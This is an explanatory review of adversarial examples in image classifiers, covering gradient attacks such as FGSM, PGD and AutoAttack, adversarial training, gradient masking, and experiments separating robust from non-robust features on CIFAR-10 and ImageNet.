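# Robust and non-robust features in image classifiers, and the use of information bottlenecks to separate them

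## Adversarial examples, attacks and adversarial training

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn from large sets of labelled pictures rather than following hand-written rules. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that someone who knows the network can make it return a wrong label by changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice. A picture altered in this way is called an adversarial example.

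One explanation for adversarial examples is that classifiers rely partly on patterns that predict the label well in ordinary images but that a tiny change to the image can reverse. Researchers call these patterns non-robust features. Several groups have tried to separate them from robust features, in some cases by adding noise in the middle of a network. Much of the dispute over these attempts concerns how strong the researchers' attacks were.

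### The parts of a classifier

A computer represents a colour picture as an array of numbers. CIFAR-10, a small benchmark that much of this research uses, has 60,000 pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so each picture consists of 3,072 numbers.

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. The sums from each filter form a map of numbers called a channel, so a layer with 64 filters outputs 64 channels. A simple non-linear function follows (often one that sets negative values to zero), and the next layer takes all the channels as input. After many layers, the network condenses the last channels into a list of numbers, and a linear layer computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of that list. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Ignition Phase*,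 write such a model as h(x) = g(f(x)), where g is the simple classifier at the end and f is everything before it.

The scores, or logits, can be any real numbers. The softmax function converts them into positive numbers that add up to one. If z_i is the logit of class i, its probability is

p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j).

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and truck give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The cross-entropy loss is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the network assigns to the true class y. The loss here is 0.41 if the picture shows a cat and 2.41 if it shows a truck.

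Training lowers this loss using its gradient, which lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. Each training step changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the next step repeats the calculation on other pictures. An attacker can do nearly the same calculation, but holds the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the pixel values. The attacker then changes the pixels in the direction that raises the loss.

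### Budgets

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) formally defines an adversarial example for an image x that the classifier correctly labels as class c. A second image z is an adversarial example for x if the highest-scoring class at z is not c, z is a valid image, and the distance between x and z is at most ε. The number ε is the perturbation budget, and its meaning depends on the norm, which is the rule for measuring distance.

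Under the L-infinity norm, the distance is the largest change to any single value. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each value by at most 8. A red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The attacker can change all 3,072 values at once, raising some and lowering others. Papers that rescale pixel values to between 0 and 1 often write the same budget as 0.031.

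The L2 norm measures ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A common L2 limit for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. An attacker could use the whole limit to change one colour value by half its range, or spread it evenly, changing each value by only about 2.3 steps out of 255. Changing every value by 8 steps gives an L2 distance of about 1.74, so robustness figures under the L2 and L∞ norms are not comparable.

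### From one step to an ensemble of attacks

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why such small changes matter. The model scores an image x by the weighted sum w·x, so adding a perturbation η changes the score by w·η. Under an L-infinity limit of ε, the attacker raises the score most by changing every value by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight. If the image has n values and the weights have average magnitude m, the score rises by εmn. The effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though the limit on each pixel stays fixed. For a CIFAR-10 picture with ε = 8/255, the shift is about 96 times the average weight magnitude.

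Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues conjectured that they are close enough to linear for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient of the loss L once and takes a single full-sized step:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇_x L).

With ε = 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, this one step made a network with no special training misclassify 89.4% of the test images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

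FGSM takes a single step based on the gradient at the starting point, but the gradient changes along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. It starts from a random point within the budget, then repeatedly computes the gradient, moves each value by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss, and clips any value more than ε from its original. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran both attacks on one CIFAR-10 network trained to resist them. Its accuracy was 87.3% on unmodified images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with seven steps and 45.8% with twenty. Measured robust accuracy therefore depends on the attack as well as the model, and it is only an upper limit on the true figure, because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist.

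Mądry and colleagues thought that PGD came close to the best any gradient-based attack could do. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. Their view has held up fairly well for adversarially trained networks but not for other defences. Croce and Hein traced some of the failures to PGD itself, because its step size is fixed, it doesn't adjust to the search's progress, and the cross-entropy loss can give it a useless gradient.

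AutoAttack is an ensemble of four attacks with settings fixed in advance. Two are versions of APGD, an improved PGD that starts with large steps, then halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far whenever progress stalls. One version increases the cross-entropy loss. The other uses a loss that divides one difference between logits by another, so multiplying all the logits by a positive constant doesn't change it. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It makes random changes to the image and keeps those that bring it closer to being misclassified.

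AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of its four attacks breaks it, so no more images can survive AutoAttack than survive its strongest attack alone. Croce and Hein's results for two CIFAR-10 networks illustrate this. The budget is 8/255 for the first network and 0.031 for the second, a 2019 model by Matan Atzmon and colleagues.

| Images | Accuracy of the network of Mądry and colleagues | Accuracy of Atzmon and colleagues' network |
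|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 87.14% | 81.30% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 44.75% | 79.67% |
| APGD, logit differences | 44.28% | 41.16% |
| FAB | 44.75% | 40.73% |
| Square Attack | 53.10% | 47.99% |
| AutoAttack | 44.04% | 40.22% |

The rule holds only if the member runs with the same settings, on the same model and the same images. With more restarts or steps, a single attack can lower accuracy more than the ensemble does. Plain PGD is not a member, so a long PGD run may occasionally do better than the ensemble. Papers also alter the ensemble. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB and tests a quarter of the CIFAR-10 test images, and its figures are about half a percentage point above the official ones. If a table gives a higher accuracy under the full AutoAttack than under one of its members, either the settings differed or there is a mistake.

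### Adversarial training

The network in the first column owes its resistance to adversarial training. A standard model minimises the average loss on unmodified images. Mądry and colleagues replaced that goal with

min over θ of E_(x,y) [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause on an image x with label y, using a perturbation δ within the budget. E averages this worst-case loss over images and labels, and the outer minimum selects the weights θ that make the average as small as possible.

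Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so adversarial training approximates it with PGD. Each training step uses PGD to perturb a batch of images, computes the loss on the perturbed images with their original labels, and adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. Because this changes the network, the next step needs newly computed perturbations. If the inner maximum were exact, a small enough loss would guarantee that no permitted change could fool the network on those images. PGD may miss the worst perturbation, so a small loss doesn't guarantee robustness, which has to be tested instead.

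The robustness gained from adversarial training depends heavily on how well the attack used in training approximates the worst-case perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mix of ordinary and FGSM loss, which cut the error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9% on MNIST. Mądry and colleagues later found that, at large perturbation budgets, networks trained only on FGSM examples fit the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces and have no resistance to PGD.

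Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unmodified images. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, one architecture reached 95.2% with standard training and 87.3% with adversarial training. Small networks trained adversarially sometimes predicted the same class for every image, although they could learn the task from unmodified images. According to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), a training step with the usual ten-step attack takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

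### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

Atzmon and colleagues' network, in the second column of the table, loses fewer than two points of accuracy under the first attack, APGD with cross-entropy, but nearly half its accuracy under the next. The likely cause is simple enough to reproduce by hand.

Multiplying all of a classifier's logits by 1,000 leaves the order of the classes unchanged, so the classifier makes the same decision on every image and is exactly as easy to fool. But the logits 2, 1 and 0 from earlier now give softmax probabilities of 1, 0 and 0, to within the computer's precision. The gradient of the cross-entropy is a sum of terms weighted by p_y − 1 for the true class and p_i for each of the others, and all of these weights are now zero. PGD therefore computes a gradient of zero and never moves from its starting point, which is the only reason the measured robust accuracy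 is high.

This is gradient masking. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs against the particular system under test, and in this case the design takes one line of code: divide the logits by 1,000 before computing the loss. Croce and Hein did this to Atzmon and colleagues' network with several divisors. Undivided, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Division alone gave a much more accurate estimate. (Atzmon and colleagues had themselves reported a robust accuracy of 43.17%, so their own evaluation was not badly off.)

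The robustness of other defences has been overestimated by much more. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Their adaptive attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially. Some of the defences used operations that have no gradient, and others ran such long chains of computation that the gradient vanished or exploded. Others added randomness, which makes any single gradient unreliable and is directly relevant to networks with injected noise.

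Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs to look for in published results. One is a one-step attack that beats a many-step attack, and another is an attack that ignores gradients but beats one that uses them. A third is accuracy that stays above zero when the attack budget has no limit. Accuracy should fall to chance well before that point because, as Mądry and colleagues pointed out, an attacker who can change every pixel value by more than half its range can turn any picture a uniform grey.

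Passing such checks does not establish that a defence is robust. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences whose designers had already attempted adaptive evaluations. They concluded that no automatic procedure can replace an attack tuned by hand. Croce and Hein likewise offer AutoAttack only as a minimum test for new defences.

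### The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by robust accuracy under AutoAttack and corrects the figure when someone finds a stronger attack. In April 2026 its top entry for CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity budget of 8/255 was a 2024 WideResNet-94-16 (94 layers and 16 times the base width) by Bartoldson and colleagues. It had 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. On the same list, the network of Mądry and colleagues has 44.04% robust accuracy, and a standard model has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy. Progress on the leaderboard seems to have slowed. *VanillaBench* (July 2026), which draws on RobustBench, counts 98 robust models in this category, none published after 2024.

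The second entry has a higher AutoAttack score, 75.28%. It adds an operator from *MeanSparse* (2024) to Bartoldson and colleagues' network. The operator blocks small variations of each channel's values around their mean, so its output there is flat and gives an attack no gradient to follow. An adaptive attack that substitutes a usable gradient on the backward pass lowers the accuracy to 73.10%. The operator appeared to add about 1.5 percentage points against AutoAttack, but under the adaptive attack the modified network scores slightly below the original's listed 73.71%, so the original's score is the better reference figure.

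Even an ideal classifier would probably score below 100% on attacked images. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their model on 300 million synthetic images and fitted curves to the results of many smaller runs. They predict from these curves that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, however large the model and the data set. They then showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best network. From this small study, they estimate that human accuracy on attacked images is also about 90%, because the perturbation changes roughly one image in ten so much that its original label no longer fits.

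## What makes a feature useful, robust or non-robust

Adversarial training may reduce accuracy on unmodified images because it discourages a network from using non-robust features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) formally defined robust and non-robust features.

### The definitions

The definitions cover two classes, such as frogs and trucks, labeled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that takes an image x and returns a real number, such as the brightness of a single pixel or a score for how furry the picture looks. Ilyas and colleagues shift and scale each feature to have mean zero and variance one across the data.

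A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

E_(x,y) [ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ.

E is the average over images and their labels. The product y · f(x) is positive when the feature has the same sign as the label, so the average measures how strongly the two correlate. It is 1 if the feature always equals the label and 0 if they are uncorrelated. If it is negative, −f is useful instead.

A feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if

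E_(x,y) [ inf over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ.

Δ(x) is the set of perturbations the attacker may apply to x, for example all those no larger than ε. The infimum (inf) is the lowest value the attacker can reach, choosing a separate δ for each image. A useful, non-robust feature has usefulness clearly above zero but is not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0, so its correlation with the label becomes negative under attack.

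These properties depend on the data and the perturbation budget ε, not on human perception. A feature can be robust at one ε and non-robust at a larger one. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) instead uses "non-robust" to mean that people cannot recognise the feature, and asks whether such features are real properties of objects or artefacts like lens flares, which can also help prediction. Under the formal definition, experiments are needed to determine whether people can recognise robust features better than non-robust ones.

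The definitions also explain why standard training has no reason to prefer robust features. In this framework a classifier predicts the sign of b + Σ w_f f(x), where w_f is the weight on feature f and b is a constant. The simplest training loss is

−E [ y · (b + Σ w_f f(x)) ].

Putting weight w on a feature with usefulness ρ lowers this loss by wρ, regardless of what an attacker could do to the feature. At the same weight, a fragile feature with usefulness 0.5 therefore lowers the loss more than a robust one with usefulness 0.4. Adversarial training instead uses the worst-case loss over all allowed perturbations. If the classifier has only one feature, weight w lowers the worst-case loss by w times the feature's robust usefulness, so any positive weight raises the loss when robust usefulness is negative. With several features, the attacker must choose a single δ that affects them all, so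 the loss depends on the robustness of their weighted combination.

### An example with 901 features

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, had already built an artificial data set in which the two kinds of feature compete. In one version, each "image" consists of 901 numbers. The first equals the label y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. The other 900 are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0.1y and variance 1.

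Each of the 900 weak features predicts the label poorly on its own, since its sign matches the label only 54% of the time. Averaging them keeps the mean at 0.1y but shrinks the standard deviation from 1 to 1/√900, or 1/30. The mean is then three standard deviations from zero, so the average has the correct sign 99.87% of the time.

An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.2 can subtract 0.2y from every number. This moves the mean of the weak features to −0.1y, so their average is correct only 0.13% of the time. The first feature moves from ±1 to ±0.8 and keeps its sign. The table also gives each feature's usefulness under the definitions above, after scaling.

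| Feature | Correct sign, no attack | Usefulness | Correct sign, attacked | Robust usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First feature | 95% | 0.90 | 95% | 0.70 |
| One weak feature | 54% | 0.10 | 46% | −0.10 |
| Average of 900 weak features | 99.87% | 0.95 | 0.13% | −0.95 |

Tsipras and colleagues proved that every classifier faces the trade-off on this data, however complex it is and however much data it learns from. Suppose an image has label +1 and its first feature is also +1. After the attack, its weak features have the same distribution as those of the other class, so it looks like an ordinary image with label −1 whose first feature is wrong. Only 5% of ordinary images have a wrong first feature, but a very accurate classifier must get most of them right. To do so, it must follow the weak features when the first feature disagrees, so it gets the attacked image wrong. Attacked images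 with a correct first feature make up 95% of the total, 19 times as many as the ordinary images they resemble.

A classifier with an error rate of e on ordinary images therefore has a robust accuracy of at most 19e. Clean accuracy of 99% allows at most 19% robust accuracy, and 96% allows at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the first feature has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

Tsipras and colleagues also proved that, with slightly stronger weak features, standard training of a support vector machine (a type of linear classifier) yields over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training leads to the classifier that relies on the first feature. They saw a similar pattern in a linear classifier that tells handwritten 5s from 7s. Standard training put weight even on pixels that barely correlated with the label, but adversarial training did not. Standard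 training on only the well-correlated pixels also gave a fairly robust classifier, and each time they added less correlated pixels, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell.

### Features that the definition lets in by accident

For linear features, robust usefulness has a simple formula, which Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, used to look for non-robust features in real images. If f(x) is a weighted sum a·x divided by its standard deviation s, then

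robust usefulness = E [ y · f(x) ] − ε‖a‖_* / s.

Here ‖a‖_* is the most that a perturbation of size 1 can change a·x. Under an L-infinity limit, it is the sum of the absolute values of the weights in a. The penalty is largest for features that vary little across the data but respond strongly to perturbations.

Goh computed both terms for CIFAR-10's frogs and trucks, using the main directions in which the pictures vary. Finer patterns were less useful and less robust, and no single direction was both useful and non-robust. Goh could build useful, non-robust features by combining directions, for example by adding up many fragile, weakly useful ones, as in the 900-feature average.

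The other way exposes a flaw in the definition. The first feature in the earlier example has a usefulness of 0.90. Suppose we add to it a pixel of pure noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, scaled up to variance one. The sum, also scaled to variance one, has a usefulness of 0.64. An adversary with a budget of 0.2 can move the scaled noise by 2 units, so the sum's robust usefulness is about −0.92. The definition therefore classes the sum as a useful, non-robust feature, although all its information about the label comes from the first feature, which is robust.

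Ilyas and colleagues themselves note in their paper that the definition admits combinations of useful robust features and useless non-robust ones, which they did not intend. In Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), *Discussion and Author Responses*, they replied to Goh that their experiments with relabelled training sets rule out such combinations as an explanation for the features they found, but they agreed that the field needs a finer definition. They also said that they had never meant to attribute every adversarial example to useful features. Overfitting can also produce adversarial examples, and another possible cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

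### The accuracy cost in real networks

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019), Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with and without adversarial training. They used Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes, into nine broad classes such as dogs and insects. The attack was 20-step PGD with an L2 budget of 3.

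| Data set and training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet, standard | 98.01% | 4.74% |
| Restricted ImageNet, adversarial | 92.39% | 81.91% |
| ImageNet, standard | 76.13% | 0.13% |
| ImageNet, adversarial | 57.90% | 35.16% |

Robust models lose about 6 points of clean accuracy with nine classes and 18 with a thousand. *VanillaBench* compares the clean accuracy of many robust models with published figures for standard models. For exact architecture matches, the average gap is 7.9 points for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 14.0 points for CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes) and 8.5 points for ImageNet at 4/255. When approximate matches are included, only two of 184 robust models beat their standard counterparts, each by 0.4 points or less. Some of the robust models were trained on extra or synthetic images that the standard ones didn't have, so these gaps may understate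 how much accuracy is lost to robustness.

Adversarial training can sometimes raise accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues found that it raised accuracy on unmodified MNIST images when the training set was very small, but lowered it when they used more data. It can also help when the test images differ from the training images. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) tested networks on five sets of small medical images. On tissue slides, adversarial training cut accuracy (averaged over classes) from 88.6% to 76.1%. With blur, noise and similar corruptions added to the test images, the standard model's accuracy fell to 24.9% and the adversarially trained model's to 45.8%. The adversarially trained model did best on corrupted images in four of the five sets. However, the corruptions were artificial, and neither model had been trained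 to handle them. Such training might have narrowed the gap.

### Whether the trade-off is unavoidable

The proof by Tsipras and colleagues applies to a data set they designed, in which the classes overlap. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether real image classes overlap too. They found that the two closest CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are 0.212 apart in the L-infinity norm. The usual perturbation budget is 0.031, so the two images would not meet even if an attacker perturbed both towards each other. The other three data sets they checked were also well separated, apart from a few duplicate or very noisy images.

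Yang and colleagues then proved that if classes are separated, a classifier can have perfect clean and robust accuracy. When images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, the classifier can pick the class whose nearest possible member is closest to the image. An unmodified image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from any other. A perturbation of size r changes each distance by at most r, so no other class can become closer than the true one. They concluded that the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy is not intrinsic to image classification.

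This goes further than their measurements support. They measured distances between images in a data set, and a few tens of thousands of points in 3,072 dimensions are nearly always far apart. Random noise images with random labels would pass the same test, although there would be nothing to learn from them. The classes also seem to come closer together than the samples do, since Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that attacks invalidate about one label in ten. The theorem shows that a robust and accurate classifier exists for the images in the data set, but finding one that also works on new images is a separate problem.

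Yang and colleagues' experiments suggest that current methods fail at this second problem. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was 99.8% accurate on unmodified training images but only 83.5% on unmodified test images. Under ten-step PGD, its accuracy was about 93% on training images and 43.5% on test images. They tried to narrow these gaps with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. On photographs of house numbers, dropout raised one robust method's clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. On CIFAR-10, the best robust accuracy rose by about four points, but that network's clean accuracy barely changed and stayed nine points below the standard model's. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the difficulty is in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and emphasises the amount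 of training data.

Another suggestion is that the classifiers are too simple. Preetum Nakkiran constructed a task on which linear classifiers cannot be both accurate and robust, and argued that a more complex classifier could be. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) proved a supporting result in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, for two classes and a classifier that can divide the space of inputs in any way. For small ε, the boundary of the best robust classifier is within a constant times √ε of the boundary of the most accurate one, or within a constant times ε if the most accurate boundary is smooth.

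The theorem assumes that the data vary continuously, which excludes the example of Tsipras and colleagues, where the first feature takes only two values. It also bounds how far the boundary moves, not how many images end up on the wrong side. For finite data, the proof requires at least about (1/ε)^(1.5d) training images, where d is the number of dimensions. For CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072 and ε = 8/255, this number has nearly 7,000 digits. Fewer images may be enough, but the result gives no practical guarantee for images.

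Much of the accuracy that classifiers now lose in becoming robust probably comes from limited data and training methods. Nobody has shown that this loss can be eliminated on natural images, and some loss of robust accuracy is unavoidable when the attack budget is large enough to change what a picture shows.

### A mismatch between two geometries

Ilyas and colleagues also analyzed a case in which a formula gives the effects of adversarial training. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the image x is drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean yμ and covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the data vary in each direction. Standard training chooses the values of μ and Σ that make the data most probable. The classifier then predicts the sign of x·Σ⁻¹μ, which gives the most weight to directions where the data vary little relative to the difference between the classes.

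For example, suppose an "image" consists of two numbers and its label y is 1 or −1. The first number has mean y and standard deviation 1, and the second has mean 0.2y and standard deviation 0.1. The second is the better predictor because its class means are further apart in standard deviations. But an attacker with an L2 budget of 0.4 can move the second number from one class mean to the other, while the same change moves the first only a fifth of the way. A change of 0.4 uses the same amount of the attacker's budget in either number, but the classifier effectively measures change in standard deviations, so the change counts ten times as much in the second. In this model, vulnerability is the mismatch between these two measures of distance.

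Ilyas and colleagues derived the extra loss that an attack causes when the attacker pays a penalty for larger perturbations:

tr [ (I + (CΣ − I)⁻¹)² ] − d.

C is the size of the penalty, d is the number of dimensions, I is the identity matrix and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If C is 2 and both directions have variance 1, the extra loss is 6. If the variances are 1.4 and 0.6, the total variance is the same but the extra loss is about 36. For a given total variance, the extra loss is lowest when the data vary equally in all directions, because the two geometries then match.

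Adversarial training learns the same mean but replaces Σ with

Σ_r = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √( (1/λ)Σ + ¼Σ² ),

where λ falls as the budget grows. (The result holds for budgets below some threshold and after a slight simplification of the attacker's problem.) When λ is very large, Σ_r is almost equal to Σ. As λ falls, the formula adds variance in every direction, which matters most where there was little to begin with. The classifier then treats the second number as noisier than it is. The table applies the formula to the two-number example with λ = 2, a value picked for illustration.

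| | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on the two numbers | 1 and 20 | 0.54 and 0.35 |
| Clean accuracy | 98.7% | 87.0% |
| Accuracy under an L2 attack of 0.4 | 8.9% | 74.3% |
| Angle between the gradient and the line joining the class means | 76° | 22° |

The last row describes the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the image raises the classifier's score fastest. For the standard classifier, the gradient is nearly at right angles to the line from one class to the other. After adversarial training, following the gradient makes an example look much more like a typical member of the other class. Ilyas and colleagues prove this improvement for the worst choice of μ.

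The model doesn't imply that robustness always reduces accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar data set on which many classifiers are perfectly accurate, standard training produces a fragile one, and adversarial training produces one that is both accurate and robust.

### Gradients that look meaningful

Something similar happens with real images. Tsipras and colleagues displayed the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel as a picture. For standard networks the picture looked like noise, while for adversarially trained ones it followed edges and other visible parts of the object. They also ran PGD with a budget much larger than the one used in training. The images it produced from adversarially trained networks often looked like the wrong class, while those from standard networks looked like noisy copies of the original. They made these comparisons by eye and described them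 as exploratory.

Later work suggests that the effect also occurs without adversarial training. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019) found it under randomised smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by combining its predictions on many noisy copies of an image. *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* (Ganz, Kawar and Elad, 2022) tested the reverse, and found that training networks to have gradients that align with human perception made them significantly more robust to attacks.

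*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) attributes perceptually aligned gradients to off-manifold robustness, meaning that the model's output changes less when a perturbation makes the image unrealistic than when it produces another realistic image. On this account, such a gradient is evidence about which changes have little effect on the model's output, but it doesn't establish that the model recognises objects the way people do.

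### Representations that people can invert

Engstrom and colleagues studied a network's representation R(x), the list of numbers it computes just before its final linear layer. They took two unrelated photographs, x_1 and x_2, and used gradient descent to find a change δ to x_1 that minimizes ‖R(x_1 + δ) − R(x_2)‖. With a standard network, the changed picture still looked like x_1 but had almost exactly the same representation as x_2.

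With an adversarially trained network, the same procedure turned the first photograph into something resembling the second. It also worked when the starting image was random noise. Getting close to the target representation required a δ far larger than the budget used in training. This suggests that the result reflects more than the small region around each image that adversarial training protects. The procedure also recovered photographs from classes that were not in the network's training data. Single entries of the representation corresponded to visible patterns. Raising one added stripes to a picture, and raising another added red limbs.

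*Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability* (2020) confirms that adversarially trained representations are almost invertible, even for unfamiliar kinds of images. It also warns against equating robust features with good ones. In CIFAR-10, for example, the colour green is a robust feature that correlates strongly with frogs because the data set lacks variety.

If someone can reconstruct the picture from a network's representation, the network has discarded little information. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a good classifier keeps only the information it needs for the label. For an exactly invertible function of a continuous input, the mutual information between input and representation (how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other) is infinite. The 2020 paper proposes that the extra information is still present, but in a form that the final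 classifier cannot use.

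## Training sets that hold only robust or only non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues built four new versions of the CIFAR-10 training set, two by making one photograph's representation match another's and two by using adversarial attacks. They designed each version so that only robust features, or only non-robust ones, would help a network classify new images. They then trained new networks on each version and tested them on the original test images.

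### Copying a model's activations into other images

The robust set starts from a ResNet-50 trained adversarially with an L2 budget of 0.5. The network's features are the entries of its representation R(x). In an ideal robust set, these features would be as useful as in the original data and all others would be useless:

E_new [ y · f(x) ] = E_original [ y · f(x) ] if the network uses f, and 0 if it does not.

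Nobody can list every feature that the network ignores, so Ilyas and colleagues approximated this goal in four steps:

1. Take a training image x with its label, for example a frog.
2. Draw a second training image x_0 at random, whatever its label. It might show a truck.
3. Change x_0 by gradient descent to bring its representation as close as possible to R(x). This takes 1,000 steps of length 0.1, with no limit on the total change.
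4. Add the altered image to the new set with the label "frog".

Whatever remains of the truck doesn't help to predict the label, because x_0 was chosen independently of the label. The procedure assumes that gradient descent doesn't change features that the network doesn't use.

The non-robust set comes from the same steps, with a standard model in place of the adversarially trained one. Its images still look mostly like x_0, so most of the labels look wrong to a person.

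Ilyas and colleagues trained new networks on each set in the standard way and attacked them with PGD under the L2 norm. They also built versions that start from random noise instead of a second photograph.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
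| Standard, robust set | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, robust set from noise | 84.10% | 48.27% | 29.40% |
| Standard, non-robust set | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Standard, non-robust set from noise | 45.60% | 1.50% | 0.0% |

Standard training on the original images gave almost no robustness, but standard training on the robust set gave a moderate amount, so the difference must come from the training images. PGD runs of up to 2,500 steps and an attack with a different loss lowered the accuracy by no more than two points. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that no standard part of training, such as the ResNet architecture or the optimiser, makes networks vulnerable on every dataset.

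A network trained on the robust set gains only part of the original network's robustness. At ε = 0.5 it keeps less than a third, and in a replication at an L-infinity budget of 8/255, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measured robust accuracy of only 2.0% (*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*). At ε = 0.25, Ilyas and colleagues traced some of the loss to overfitting and to the mismatch between altered and ordinary images. Robust accuracy was 77.3% on the altered training images, 62.5% on test images altered in the same way and 48.3% on ordinary test images, so each factor lowered it by about 15 points.

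The 87.7% clean accuracy from the non-robust set is surprising because most of its images look like something other than their label. But a standard model uses both robust and non-robust features, so copying its activations may copy some of both.

### Relabelling adversarial examples

The other two sets limit how far each image may change, which gives more control over the features that change with it. Ilyas and colleagues trained a standard ResNet-50, picked a target class t for each training image x, and used 100 steps of PGD to find

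x_adv = argmin over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of L(x′, t).

This targeted attack lowers the loss for class t instead of raising the loss for the true class. The L2 budget was 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for Restricted ImageNet. The new set stores x_adv with the label t, so a picture of a cat might be labeled as a deer. By definition, a small perturbation cannot reverse the robust features, so these still indicate a cat. The standard model now classifies the picture as a deer, so some non-robust features must indicate a deer.

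In the randomly relabelled set, t is equally likely to be any class, including the true one. In the set with fixed relabelling, t is always the next class in the list, so every cat is labelled a deer and every truck an aeroplane. New networks underwent standard training on these sets and were tested on unmodified, correctly labelled images.

| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
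|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random relabelling | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed relabelling | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The CIFAR-10 figures are easier to interpret, because the ten classes are the same size and random guessing gives 10% accuracy. In Restricted ImageNet, 118 of the 203 classes taken from ImageNet are dogs, so the results depend heavily on how well a network recognises dogs.

With random relabelling, the robust features of the original picture don't predict the new label, so a network loses nothing by ignoring them. With fixed relabelling, they predict it very well, because everything that looks like a cat is labelled "deer". A network that learned this rule would call every cat in the test set a deer. Fixed relabelling therefore gives lower accuracy but stronger evidence, since the network must learn the non-robust features despite an easy alternative.

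Ilyas and colleagues found that after fixed relabelling, the network gave the correct class for 43.7% of test images. It gave the next class in the list, which training had paired with the image's robust features, for 16.2%, and another class for the remaining 40%. Non-robust features thus had more influence than robust ones, but the robust ones probably caused some of the errors.

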